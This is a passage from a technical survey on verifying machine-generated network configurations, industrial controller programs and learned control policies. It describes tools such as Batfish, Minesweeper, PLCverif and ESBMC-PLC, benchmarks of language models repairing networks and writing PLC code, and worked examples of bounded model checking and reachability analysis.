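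In the university example, packets from n1 reach the private network if they go through n2, but n3 discards those it receives. This violates what Fogel and colleagues call multipath consistency, which requires a packet either to arrive along all its possible paths or to be dropped along all of them. Batfish returns a specific packet, shows both its paths, and identifies the discard rule on n3 as the cause of the loss. Operators could easily miss this fault without such a check, because routers usually keep a connection on one path and a customer whose first attempt failed would probably succeed after a few retries.

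Fogel and colleagues ran Batfish on two large university networks, and the operators confirmed that most of the violations it found were errors. Brown and colleagues have since rewritten most of Batfish. They report that the new version computes the data plane about a thousand times faster and analyses networks of thousands of devices within minutes. It can also follow packets whose addresses change on the way. For firewalls that let in replies to connections made from inside, it works out which connections could exist and then traces the replies back.

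Even with a fast verifier, writing the predicates takes care. Brown and colleagues note that "hosts in group A should reach hosts in group B" can mean four things, depending on whether "hosts" means all of them or at least one in each group. Checking every possible packet can also produce violations that nobody cares about. For example, a predicate that host A must reach service B fails if the network drops packets sent from A with a false source address, though dropping them is correct. A long list of such violations can hide a real error, so Batfish's developers added default settings that exclude many of them.

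### Covering every failure and every announcement

The same university network had a fault that did not affect traffic while all its links were working. The customer had two groups of addresses, and the operators had left one of them, 3.3.3.0/24, out of a filter on n2. Traffic for that group went through n1, so a failure of n1 or its link to the customer would have cut those addresses off. Batfish found the fault by simulating failures.

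However, each run of Batfish covers one environment. A network with 50 links has 1,276 combinations with at most two failed links, and in each the network may behave differently depending on what neighbouring networks announce. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents Minesweeper, a tool that describes all the network's *stable states* in one formula instead of going through these cases one by one. In a stable state, no router would change its choice of route given what its neighbours currently offer. The formula includes a variable for whether each link has failed, and others for the announcements from outside.

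If N is this formula and P is the property the engineer wants, Minesweeper uses a solver to search for a solution to N ∧ ¬P. Any solution describes a stable state that violates P, including the failed links and announcements that lead to it.

A small example, adapted from Beckett and colleagues, shows why the routers must be considered together. Outside network A connects to router R1, while B and C connect to router R2. All three offer a route to the same destination, and each router advertises only its chosen route to the other. The operators have set R1 to prefer B, then A, then C, and R2 to prefer C, then B, then A. The property to check is that R1 always sends its traffic through A.

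When everything works, R2 chooses C and does not advertise B to R1. R1 therefore chooses A, and the property holds. If the link to C fails, R2 switches to B and advertises it to R1, which then also switches to B. The solver would return this link failure as a counterexample. An engineer who looked only at R1's configuration, or only at the working network, could not have predicted the violation.

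Beckett and colleagues used Minesweeper to check four properties of 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations. Some were potentially serious because they could have let an outside network take over a router's management address by announcing a particular route. Minesweeper verified properties of synthetic networks with hundreds of routers in under five minutes.

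VeriFlow, which Khurshid and colleagues presented in 2013, checks each forwarding rule as a central controller sends it to the network's switches. A new rule can affect only the packets that match it, so VeriFlow divides those packets into groups that the network handles identically, builds a forwarding graph for each group and tests the required properties. If a rule redirects traffic for 10.5.0.0/16, VeriFlow can ignore all other destinations. Checking only the affected packets suits a generator that issues frequent small changes. But as Beckett and colleagues point out, tools of this kind examine only the current forwarding state, so they would not find a faulty backup route until a link had failed.

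### Comparing behaviour before and after a change

Engineers often review a configuration change by reading a text diff, which lists the lines that differ between the old file and the new one. The length of the diff is a poor guide to the effect of the change. In the firewall example, swapping two lines let every guest attempt to log in to the management hosts.

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into 231 networks. On average, the faults changed only 0.44 per cent of the configuration lines but 6.8 per cent of the predicates describing the network's forwarding. In the worst case, almost half of the predicates changed.

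Two configurations can also differ in their text but do the same thing. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (Politis, 2026) compares two ways of switching on a routing protocol for a router's four connections, one using a single line and the other using four. Both have the same effect on the router, but a standard measure of text similarity gives them a score of about 0.55, where 1 means identical.

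*Differential checking* instead compares the behaviour of the old and new configurations. The verifier computes the data plane for each in the same environment and lists every source-destination pair whose traffic the two treat differently. If the engineer asked the generator to move one office's traffic onto a new link, any difference involving another office is a regression. The engineer has to account only for the differences, as when comparing mined specifications.

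*Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools for checking network changes. DNA finds properties that have changed. Rela checks that the intended changes to paths take place and that no others do. Campion locates the parts of two configurations that behave differently, for example after a company replaces one manufacturer's router with another's.

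The comparison is useful only if the verifier gives the same result each time it analyses the same network. Batfish's developers therefore avoided simulating the routers in random order, which might have changed some routes between runs even when the configuration stayed the same. Like the comparison of access policies, differential checking treats existing faults as correct, so repairing one will show up as an unexpected difference unless the engineer lists the repair as expected.

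### How often language models repair a network correctly

Protogeros and colleagues used differential checking to build Cornetto, a benchmark that tests whether language models can repair faulty networks. They started with maps of real networks with 20 to 754 routers and generated a working configuration for each. They then introduced one to eight faults, drawn from 27 types, such as a wrong subnet mask or two routers with the same address. They applied each of 77 fault combinations to a small, a medium and a large network, which gave 231 test cases.

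Each model received the map, the faulty configurations and a list of the predicates that no longer held. The configurations had 16,100 lines on average. The model had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and supply edits. It got a second attempt only if its answer was in the wrong format. Batfish then computed the repaired network's data plane, and Cornetto compared it with predicates mined from the original working network.

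Two scores summarise the result. Write F for the number of broken predicates that the repair restores, U for the number that stay broken, and R for the number that held before the repair and are broken by it (regressions). Then

fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose a fault breaks ten predicates, and a repair restores eight of them but breaks five others. The fault and the repair together broke 15 predicates, so the fix score is 8/15, or 53 per cent, and the regression rate is 5/15, or 33 per cent. A full success requires the repair to restore every predicate the fault broke and break no others. The share of healthy predicates that the model broke would usually be far smaller than the regression rate, because the networks had 12,700 predicates on average.

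Protogeros and colleagues tested nine models. The best seven scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

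The other two, Grok 4.1 Fast and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, had fix scores below 5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B also had the lowest regression rate, at 2.0 per cent, probably because it made so few changes of any consequence.

The best model fully repaired only about a quarter of the networks. When a network had several faults, models often found some of them and stopped. Models sometimes identified a fault correctly but repaired it incorrectly. Scores fell as configurations grew longer, but most models did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files. This suggests that they needed the surrounding routers' configurations to understand the faults.

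Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost the same share of networks, but Gemini's regression rate was three times as high. Claude is therefore the safer choice if operators deploy repairs without checking them. If a verifier rejects every repair that is incomplete or causes regressions, the two models would supply about the same number of usable repairs, and Gemini becomes more attractive because it cost 4 cents per attempt, compared with 42 cents for Claude.

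Cornetto's check is stricter than an operator's would be because it counts a repair as a regression if it changes any mined predicate, even one the owners would not have cared about. It is also more lenient because it tests only one environment, so a repair that destroys a backup route can count as a full success. The models could not correct their repairs after seeing the verifier's results, a method discussed under repair below.

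Developers have since replaced the leading models in the table, so current models would probably score higher. Politis's experiment includes a newer model but tests an easier task. He gave three free chatbots a diagram of six routers belonging to two organisations and asked each once for a complete routing configuration. He then entered the commands into emulated Cisco routers and compared the resulting routing tables with those from a configuration he had written himself.

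ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, produced every expected route. Gemini 3 Flash configured the two border routers correctly but did not have them pass the routes they learned from the other organisation to the routers behind them. Those routers had only two of their six expected routes. Mistral's Le Chat produced one in six of the expected routes on every router.

Politis scored one answer per model on one small network, which is little evidence. The score also divides the number of routes the model produced by the number expected, assuming that the model never produces a route that should not exist. It would not penalize a safety problem such as an unwanted route into a private network. This fits the survey by Bilal and colleagues, which found fairly strong evidence for systems that look up information or diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for systems that change configurations.

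### Working out what each line must do

A proof that a configuration meets its specification does not show which lines are responsible, which matters to anyone who edits the configuration later. Rules that are stricter than necessary can also go unnoticed. Suppose a company must not announce its private addresses, 10.0.0.0/16, to other networks. A filter that blocks exactly those addresses passes verification, but so does one that blocks all of 10.0.0.0/8, including routes the company needs.

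Zhang and colleagues' SpecLens system computes what each line must satisfy, assuming the rest of the configuration stays the same. For this filter, the blocked range must include all of 10.0.0.0/16, and the requirement also limits how the filter treats shorter prefixes. An engineer who sees that requirement next to "10.0.0.0/8" can tell that the range is wider than necessary.

SpecLens first uses Batfish to simulate the routes of a configuration that has passed verification. For each router, it records the routes that the neighbours advertise, the one the router selects and the details of the result. If every router still matches its part of this record, the whole network behaves as before, so SpecLens can analyse one router at a time.

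SpecLens examines a field, such as the address range in a filter, by replacing it with an unknown. It builds a formula for the values that would leave the router's behaviour unchanged, and a solver simplifies the formula. If every value would leave the behaviour unchanged, SpecLens marks the field as unconstrained. On the ten-router Internet2 network, the analysis took ten minutes for each destination and covered almost 90,000 places in the configuration. Only 1.8 per cent of them were constrained, so an engineer could ignore most of the configuration when checking whether an edit would affect that destination.

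Each constraint applies to one edit at a time. Suppose one line of a filter accepts 10.0.0.0/8 and another accepts 10.1.0.0/16. Either line alone would let in a route to 10.1.0.0/16, so SpecLens reports each as unconstrained. If an engineer deletes both, the route disappears. SpecLens warns people who edit several places on the same router and can compute a joint constraint, which here would require at least one of the lines to keep accepting the route. A generator that uses these constraints to check its own edits would need the joint version, since it may well change many lines at once.

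Fifteen professional operators and eight graduate students tried SpecLens on four tasks, in which they had to decide which proposed edits were safe. With the constraints, they were 52 per cent more accurate on average and took 23 per cent less time. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for the two harder tasks, and the saving in time only for the hardest. The professionals gained less than the students, mainly because they were already better at the tasks.

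Participants could also use AI assistants. One professional, working without the constraints, asked an assistant about a line of the configuration. The assistant correctly explained what the line did but left out a later rule that depended on it, and the professional approved an unsafe change.

SpecLens can also raise false alarms because its constraints preserve the exact routes it observed. An edit that moves traffic to an equally good backup path violates these constraints even if the specification still holds. SpecLens does not yet cover access lists or firewall rules, although Zhang and colleagues expect these to be easy to add.

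### Where the model differs from the network

All these tools analyse a model of the network, so their results depend on how closely it matches the real devices. Brown and colleagues found that most of their modelling problems came from unusual combinations of settings whose effect the manufacturers had not documented, and rarely from differences between versions of a manufacturer's software. For example, a router can be configured to filter a neighbour's routes with a policy that nobody has defined. The router might then accept all the routes or reject them all, and a verifier that assumes the wrong behaviour may report that an unsafe network is safe. Generated configurations may have this problem more often if language models combine commands in ways that engineers usually avoid.

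To find such differences, Batfish's developers build small test networks with the manufacturers' own software, including deliberate departures from the recommended settings. They record the resulting routes and check daily that Batfish still predicts them. These tests catch errors only in the combinations that somebody thought to test. Brown and colleagues say the testing has greatly reduced the number of errors but cannot guarantee that the model matches reality.

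Tools can also conflict with one another. When Zhang and colleagues used Batfish and Minesweeper together, they had to resolve several inconsistencies between the two models. They also had to remove the part of Internet2's configuration that governed routing inside the network, because Minesweeper did not support it. A proof about the remaining configuration does not rule out faults in the part they removed.

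Simpler checks are less affected by these problems. Batfish can find policies that a configuration mentions but never defines, addresses that two devices share, and mismatched settings at the two ends of a connection. These checks need little or no simulation, and they point to the faulty line. It makes sense to run them first, because a missing policy is much harder to recognise from a lost packet at the other end of the network.

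Timing causes a different kind of error. In some networks, the final routes depend on which router receives an announcement first. Brown and colleagues describe two border routers that each prefer to send traffic through the other. In a real network, the first to receive an outside route announces it to the other, and the routes settle. If a simulator updates both routers at the same moment, they can switch back and forth between routes forever. Batfish prevents this by not letting neighbouring routers exchange routes simultaneously, but it then settles on only one of the possible outcomes. The real network may settle on another, in which a property that holds in Batfish's outcome might fail.

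Minesweeper's formula covers every stable outcome, but if a network has no stable state, N ∧ ¬P has no solution and every property seems to hold. An engineer can detect this vacuous success, which conflicting assumptions also produce, by using the solver to check whether N alone has a solution. Neither tool covers the seconds when routers are moving from one set of routes to another and packets may briefly take a forbidden path. Engineers have to control that risk through the order in which they install the changes.

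The size of a network limits how thoroughly an operator can check it. Simulating one environment is practical for thousands of devices, but analysing all stable states at once takes much more computation. When Zhang and colleagues tried to derive their line-by-line constraints from a formula for the whole network, the calculation exceeded its four-hour limit on every data-centre network they tried that had more than 20 routers. SpecLens handled 1,280 routers in 25 minutes by simulating the routes first and then analysing each router separately, but its results apply only to the routes it simulated. An operator of a large network might therefore simulate every proposed change in a few likely environments and reserve the full analysis for constraints that must hold under any failure, such as keeping guests away from payroll.

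## Checking generated programs for industrial controllers

### The scan cycle

Unlike a simple firewall, which treats identical packets alike, a controller program may respond differently to identical sensor readings because it stores information about earlier events. A verifier therefore has to consider whole sequences of readings.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its program in a loop. In each pass, called a *scan*, it copies the sensor readings into memory, runs the program from top to bottom using that copy, then sends the results to the motors, valves and lamps. Timers, counters and other stored variables keep their values for the next scan. A scan typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, according to Dantas and colleagues.

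The order of instructions within a scan can change what a program does. Dantas and colleagues examined a stairwell-light program supplied with a commercial controller board. The program is a *ladder diagram*, a notation that resembles a relay circuit and has "rungs" that the PLC evaluates in order. Pressing a button should toggle the light. One instruction switches a stored variable on if it is off, and the next switches it off if it is on. The second instruction reads the value the first has just written, so the variable is always off by the end of the scan. As a result, the button can never turn the light on, but this is not obvious from the diagram.

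A verifier represents such a program as a *transition system*, which consists of the possible initial states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and set of inputs. The state contains everything the PLC stores between scans. Verifiers usually let the sensor readings take any value in each scan, so a proof covers every sequence of readings.

### A motor and its guard

Suppose a language model writes this program in Structured Text, an industrial language similar to Pascal:

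```
IF START AND GUARD THEN MOTOR := TRUE; END_IF;
IF STOP THEN MOTOR := FALSE; END_IF;
```

GUARD is true while the machine's guard is closed. The constraint is that the motor may be on only when the guard is closed, so MOTOR → GUARD must hold at the end of every scan. If M is the motor's state before a scan and M′ its state afterwards, the two lines amount to

M′ = (M ∨ (START ∧ GUARD)) ∧ ¬STOP

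*Bounded model checking* writes out this rule once for each scan, up to a chosen limit, and asks a solver for inputs that violate the specification. The motor is off initially, so after one scan

M₁ = START₁ ∧ GUARD₁ ∧ ¬STOP₁

A violation would need M₁ to be true and GUARD₁ to be false, which is impossible. With two scans, the solver finds a counterexample:

| Scan | START | GUARD | STOP | MOTOR afterwards |
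|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

Someone has opened the guard while the motor was running, and the program has no instruction to stop it. A reviewer might miss this because the program does check the guard, but only when starting the motor. The following line corrects the fault:

```
MOTOR := (MOTOR OR START) AND GUARD AND NOT STOP;
```

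Now M′ = (M ∨ START) ∧ GUARD ∧ ¬STOP. M′ can be true only if GUARD is true, whatever the value of M. The motor is off at the start, so by induction the specification is an invariant and holds after any number of scans.

The corrected program can still be dangerous. If the start button jams in the pressed position, the motor will restart as soon as someone closes the guard. Preventing this requires another specification, such as one that lets the motor start only after a new press of the button.

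### Properties that depend on a longer history

Induction over a single scan can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose a PLC sends a sensor signal through two redundant channels, each with two memory cells. Each scan moves the first cell's value to the second cell, which is the channel's output, and stores the new reading in the first. All cells start as false, and the two outputs must always agree.

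The two first cells always agree in states the program can reach, but the verifier doesn't limit its check to those states. It checks every state in which the outputs agree, including states in which the first cells differ. One scan later, those different values reach the outputs and the proof fails.

*k-induction* uses a longer history. The verifier checks that the specification holds for the first k scans, then that whenever it holds for k consecutive scans, it also holds for the next one. With k = 2, the proof succeeds because both first cells must have received the same reading in the second of the two scans, so the outputs will agree in the third.

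For some programs, no value of k is enough. Suppose two counters count the same pulses and each switches on its output at five. The verifier may start from a state where one counter is at three and the other at four. Both outputs are off, and they can stay off for any number of scans if no pulses arrive. The next pulse would then switch on one output but not the other, so k-induction fails for every k. The proof needs an additional invariant, that the two counts are always equal.

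*IC3* is an algorithm that searches for such invariants automatically. For each number of scans, it keeps a set containing every state reachable within that many scans, and possibly others. When one of these sets contains a state that could lead to a violation, IC3 checks whether any state in the previous set can reach it in one scan. If none can, IC3 adds a condition that excludes the state, along with similar states where possible. In the two-channel example, it could find that the first cells always agree. The proof is complete when two successive sets are the same, because no scan can lead out of that set. If IC3 instead traces a violation back to an initial state, it has found a counterexample.

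A verifier can also compute all reachable states, for example with the binary decision diagrams that Batfish uses for packets. This works for the channels and the counters, but the number of states can be very large. A single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and a program may contain several timers.

### PLCverif at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif for its own control systems and released it as open-source software in 2020. As Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022) describe in *PLCverif*, the tool translates a program for a Siemens controller into a transition system. The engineer states the requirement as an assertion in the code or by filling in a sentence template. PLCverif removes parts of the program that cannot affect whether the requirement holds and sends the rest to one of four model checkers. If the model checker finds a counterexample,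 PLCverif can produce a file of input values for replaying it on a simulator or a real controller.

Some of CERN's programs were still too large for PLCverif to verify as a whole. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues were considering a method that replaces each function in the program with arbitrary outputs. If the simplified program satisfies the requirement, so does the original. If it fails, the verifier restores the functions one at a time until it finds a genuine counterexample or none remains.

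Engineers have used PLCverif on systems that protect people from radiation. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that PLCverif helped them improve the specification and correct bugs in the personnel protection system of a CERN accelerator before it entered service. The German accelerator centre GSI later asked CERN to verify the program that keeps people out of areas exposed to its particle beams. That program has too many possible configurations to test them all.

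*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another verified it. They corrected the discrepancies they found until the program matched the formal requirements. The program was human-written, but the same division of work suits generated programs because it keeps the specification separate from the generator.

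The GSI program also called functions whose code Siemens keeps hidden. The verification team simulated each function, recorded its outputs over time and wrote a substitute, then used PLCverif to check that the substitute reproduced the recordings. For one function, which reports an error if equipment does not respond in time, the substitute took about 100 lines. The PLCverif check covers only the situations that the team simulated. If a hidden function behaves differently from its substitute in other situations, the proof about the whole program may not apply to the real controller.

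### ESBMC-PLC and its limits

PLCverif reads Siemens languages, but many safety interlocks are ladder diagrams. In 2026, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior published a series of tools that verify ladder diagrams with ESBMC, an existing model checker. ESBMC-PLC turns the diagram into a loop in which each pass represents one controller scan, then tries to find a proof by k-induction.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC-GraphPLC* that an early version of the tool accepted diagrams in a common graphical format but translated none of their logic, so every variable stayed false. It passed a specification that a pump may run only when the pool is low, because the pump never ran in the model. The current version refuses most constructs it cannot translate and checks for vacuous results, but it still silently drops jump instructions in some diagrams.

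Dantas and colleagues tested this version on 241 labelled programs. It proved 127 safe and found violations in 90, all in agreement with the labels. It refused 17 programs, and its "safe" verdicts on the remaining seven did not count because an arithmetic overflow could occur. The researchers had corrected one label after an earlier run disagreed with it, and verification by another method supported the correction. They had written 217 of the programs themselves, so the results may not apply to industrial code.

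ESBMC-PLC accepted only 115 of the 413 ladder programs collected from GitHub projects to test its translation on other people's work. Its unsupported features include multiple tasks, comparisons within a rung's logic and two other graphical PLC languages. A solver could compare the translation with an independent compiler's output for 104 of the accepted programs, and the two always agreed after one scan. Most of these programs were very small, with a median of six elements.

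ESBMC's version of k-induction is also weaker than the method described above. After fixing a bug that had produced a wrong verdict, its developers made the inductive step stricter, and ESBMC now proves only properties that a single scan preserves. ESBMC-PLC therefore could not prove any correct version of the two-channel or two-counter programs, although it found the fault in every broken version. PLCverif, using a model checker that computes the reachable states, proved all the correct versions.

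This undercuts a claim Dantas and colleagues made in June, that their tool gave strictly stronger guarantees than PLCverif. At that point they had translated four programs for nuXmv, one of PLCverif's model checkers, but had not run PLCverif itself. nuXmv took at least 85 seconds on programs with two timers and ran out of time on one with eight, while ESBMC took less than 0.2 seconds. In the October experiments, they ran PLCverif on 207 programs, some with timers. It agreed with ESBMC-PLC on every one and never took more than two seconds. The earlier delays may have had more to do with how the researchers encoded the timers.

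In one of the June examples, a program starts motor A, then switches A off and motor B on after a delay. One specification forbids the motors from running at the same time, and another forbids B from running without A. Together they forbid B from ever running, so any program that switches from A to B must violate one of them. ESBMC reported a violation, which Dantas and colleagues describe as a safety defect in the program, but the specifications seem to be at fault.

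### Workflows that generate and check

LLM4PLC (2024) was an early system that combined a language model with these checks. The model writes Structured Text and repairs it using errors from a compiler and a model checker, with help from a user. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding, debugging and verification among several agents, and compiles each program before checking formal properties. AutoPLC retrieves similar programs and documentation, then uses compiler errors to correct its code, but does no formal verification.

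*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, from the manufacturers Midea and KUKA, that checks programs in three stages. An agent first uses a checklist to compare the program with the written requirements. It then compiles the program as part of the existing project, and finally runs it with chosen inputs to see whether the outputs are right. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so the program SemaPLC releases is always the one it checked. If a check still fails after two repairs, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete.

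In one task, a refinery controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. SemaPLC's first version of the program compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test of the running program exposed the error, and the agent corrected it and repeated the checks.

Tu and colleagues compared the four systems using seven language models. They used 117 standalone tasks and 65 that required new code for an existing project. These are the averages:

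| System | Standalone tasks passed (%) | Project tasks that compiled (%) | Project behaviour score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2 | 58.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4 | 81.5 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9 | 71.2 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6 | 89.4 | 52.2 |

The behaviour score measures how closely a program's outputs match those of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC's advantage was much smaller with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, where it scored 65.4 on project behaviour against 63.6 for Agents4PLC. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much scores varied between runs.

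To pass a standalone task, a program needed PLCverif to prove at least 80 per cent of its properties, so a program with five properties could pass even if one was false. In a separate analysis of programs from SemaPLC, PLCverif could not reach a verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. Tu and colleagues also had to revise 53 of the benchmark's 117 tasks to correct problems such as wrong constants and contradictory properties.

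### PLCWorld's simulated plant

The checks above examine the program's variables and outputs. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether generated programs would make equipment do its job. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece.

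PLCWorld connects each program to a simulated plant. If C is the program's stored state, X the sensor readings, Y the outputs and P the state of the plant, then each scan works as follows:

(C′, Y) = program(C, X)

P′ = F(P, Y)

X′ = H(P′)

F describes how the equipment responds to the outputs during a scan, and H gives the resulting sensor readings, which the program receives in the next scan. For example, a gripper command produces a "holding" signal only after the simulated gripper has had time to close on the part.

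Kim and colleagues created 100 tasks based on control patterns in real industrial projects. Half involve positioning equipment, and half involve moving materials. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks coordinate several functions within a job, and hard tasks have separate jobs competing for the same equipment. Each task has one or more operating conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, making 473 task-condition pairs in total.

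The simulator records success and safety separately, so a program can succeed while breaking a safety rule, or fail without breaking one. A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with the required steps in the right order. It is unsafe if it breaks a stated rule at any point, for example by moving equipment into an occupied space.

Kim and colleagues also tested the benchmark. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, which led to 18 revisions. Reference programs succeeded without violations in all 473 cases, and the simulator detected each of the 542 deliberately faulty programs under at least one condition.

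They then asked six language models to write each program three times, without tools or feedback. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall success rate, but it succeeded in only 24.51 per cent of hard cases, compared with 83.96 per cent of easy ones and 84.09 per cent of medium ones. On the hard positioning tasks, 65 per cent of its runs broke a safety rule. The hard tasks also involved many more signals, so competition for equipment may not explain the whole drop.

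In most of the unsuccessful or unsafe runs, the program missed its deadline. Doubling the final deadline fixed only 45 of 2,429 such runs, so many of the programs were probably stuck rather than slow, although some tasks also had intermediate deadlines that stayed the same.

### Did the extra checks help?

Kim and colleagues also adapted the four workflows to PLCWorld, ran each with GPT-5.5, and compared the results with a single GPT-5.5 attempt at each task. *Failure after acceptance* is the share of cases in which a program passed an initial check but failed the task, broke a safety rule, or both. The initial check covered only the program's format and declared inputs and outputs. The last column comes from separate runs on 18 tasks.

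| Method | Task success (%) | Failure after acceptance (%) | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.1 | 39.2 | 12,000 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9 | 44.3 | 48,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9 | 48.8 | 73,000 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0 | 40.7 | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4 | 45.5 | 524,000 |

None of the workflows consistently improved on GPT-5.5 alone. AutoPLC was slightly more successful overall, but the difference was well within the margin of error. On hard tasks, it did better at moving materials and worse at positioning equipment. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild or change parts of each workflow, so the original versions might perform differently.

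Formal verification was rarely completed, so these results provide little evidence about its value when it is. Agents4PLC's model checker ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, with a limit of two minutes for each attempt. LLM4PLC obtained formal approval for only one task, and there the model checker examined a model of the plan written by GPT-5.5, which might not match the final program.

The programs for 89 tasks passed SemaPLC's own checks, but they succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases and broke safety rules in 81. SemaPLC derived its runtime tests from the same written requirements as the programs, so misreading the requirements could affect both.

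Agents4PLC's results also raise doubts about the generated properties, which may often have been wrong or stricter than the tasks required. Agents4PLC proved all the properties for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. On another 14 tasks, the model checker was still finding violations when Agents4PLC ran out of repair attempts, yet those programs succeeded in 49 of 53 cases, almost the same rate. However, the two groups were small and contained different tasks.

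### A shared misreading

One program that Agents4PLC verified had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. In the task description, a sensor called X22 confirmed that the receiver *had received* the workpiece. The generated program instead treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was *ready*, and waited for it before opening the gripper.

The generated properties contained the same mistake. One made the command to open the gripper depend on X22, and another required X22 to be true whenever the program gave that command before finishing the task. The model checker proved that the program satisfied both properties.

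In the simulated plant, X22 could become true only after the gripper had released the workpiece, but the program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. The gripper therefore stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three operating conditions. No safety violation occurred, so a safety check alone would not have revealed the problem either.

The model checker had no model of the plant and allowed X22 to change at any time. In some of the runs it explored, X22 became true while the gripper still held the workpiece, so the program appeared able to finish. If the engineer had added the assumption that X22 becomes true only after a release, a test of whether the gripper could ever open would have failed. Someone has to read the sensor's description correctly to write that assumption, preferably someone working independently of the generator.

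### Proofs without a plant and simulations without a proof

If sensors are allowed to take any value, the verifier considers every sequence of readings the real plant could produce and many that it could not. This is cautious for safety properties of the program's variables, so a proof that the motor command is off whenever GUARD is false remains valid when the real guard is connected. But for a claim that something can happen, such as the gripper opening, the extra sequences can make an impossible outcome look possible.

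They can also cause false alarms, which is why the proof about the water tank needed a limit on how fast the water rises.

Even a valid proof about the motor command does not show that nobody can reach a moving blade. GUARD is the reading taken at the start of a scan, so if someone opens the guard just afterwards, the program will not respond until the next scan. With 10-millisecond scans, the command could stay on for almost 20 milliseconds, and a heavy blade might then keep spinning for several seconds. The engineer would also need to model how quickly the blade stops and perhaps add a lock to the guard.

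A simulated plant can include such delays, but it tests only the runs that someone chooses. PLCWorld has fewer than five operating conditions per task on average. When Kim and colleagues ran their deliberately faulty programs, 16 of the 739 runs passed because the conditions did not trigger the fault. Each of those programs failed under other conditions, but a fault that appears only under an untested condition would go unnoticed.

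The simulated equipment may also behave differently from real equipment. PLCWorld does not model contact forces or the bending of parts, and Kim and colleagues have not compared its responses with measurements from physical machines. A gripper that holds a workpiece in every simulated run might drop a real one covered in oil.

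## Checking learned control policies against a model of the plant

### Why the plant has to be included

A simulation follows one run at a time. Given equations for the plant, a verifier can follow all the runs from a range of starting states together. This suits learned control policies, which respond to continuous measurements and contain no rules a reviewer could read.

Suppose a neural network controls a car's emergency brake. Each braking action changes the distance and speed that the network receives as input a tenth of a second later. A slightly weak response can lead to states that were rare in training, where the network's next response may be worse. The verifier therefore has to analyse the closed loop of network and car.

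Write x for the state, π(x) for the policy's action and f for the plant's response. Then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

The *reachable set* Xₜ contains every state the loop can be in after t steps, starting anywhere in X₀. If U is the set of unsafe states, the loop is safe up to step T when

Xₜ ∩ U = ∅ for t = 0, 1, …, T

Verifiers usually compute an over-approximation of Xₜ, so an overlap with U may be a false alarm.

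### One step at a time

The simplest method represents each set as a box, meaning a range for every state variable. The verifier first bounds the network's output over the box. It then applies the plant's equations to the ranges of states and actions to get a new box that contains every possible next state. It compares this box with U and repeats the steps from the new box.

The verifier stops at a chosen horizon, such as five seconds. It can also stop if a new box lies entirely inside an earlier one. The proof then covers runs of any length, because every later state must fall in a box the verifier has already checked.

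Consider a plant whose next state is x + u, and a policy u = −0.5x. The state starts between 1 and 2, and anything at or below 0.2 is unsafe. Over that range, u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two ranges gives

1 + (−1) = 0 and 2 + (−0.5) = 1.5

The new box runs from 0 to 1.5 and overlaps the unsafe set, but this is a false alarm. The lower limit combines the state 1 with the action that the policy would take at 2. If the verifier remembers that u depends on x, it gets

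x + u = x − 0.5x = 0.5x

which lies between 0.5 and 1, so the first step is safe.

The same calculation gives 0.25 to 0.5 for the second step and 0.125 to 0.25 for the third. The third set contains unsafe states, and this time the alarm is real because a run that starts at 1 reaches exactly 0.125. A proof with a two-step horizon would have missed this violation.

A better policy, u = −0.5(x − 1), pulls the state towards 1 instead of 0. The next state is 0.5x + 0.5, so the range from 1 to 2 becomes 1 to 1.5. This new range lies inside the starting range, so the loop stays safe at every later step.

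### Tighter bounds

Neural networks are not straight lines, so keeping track of the dependence on x takes more work. A common building block is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, for example, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5

for any slope α between 0 and 1.

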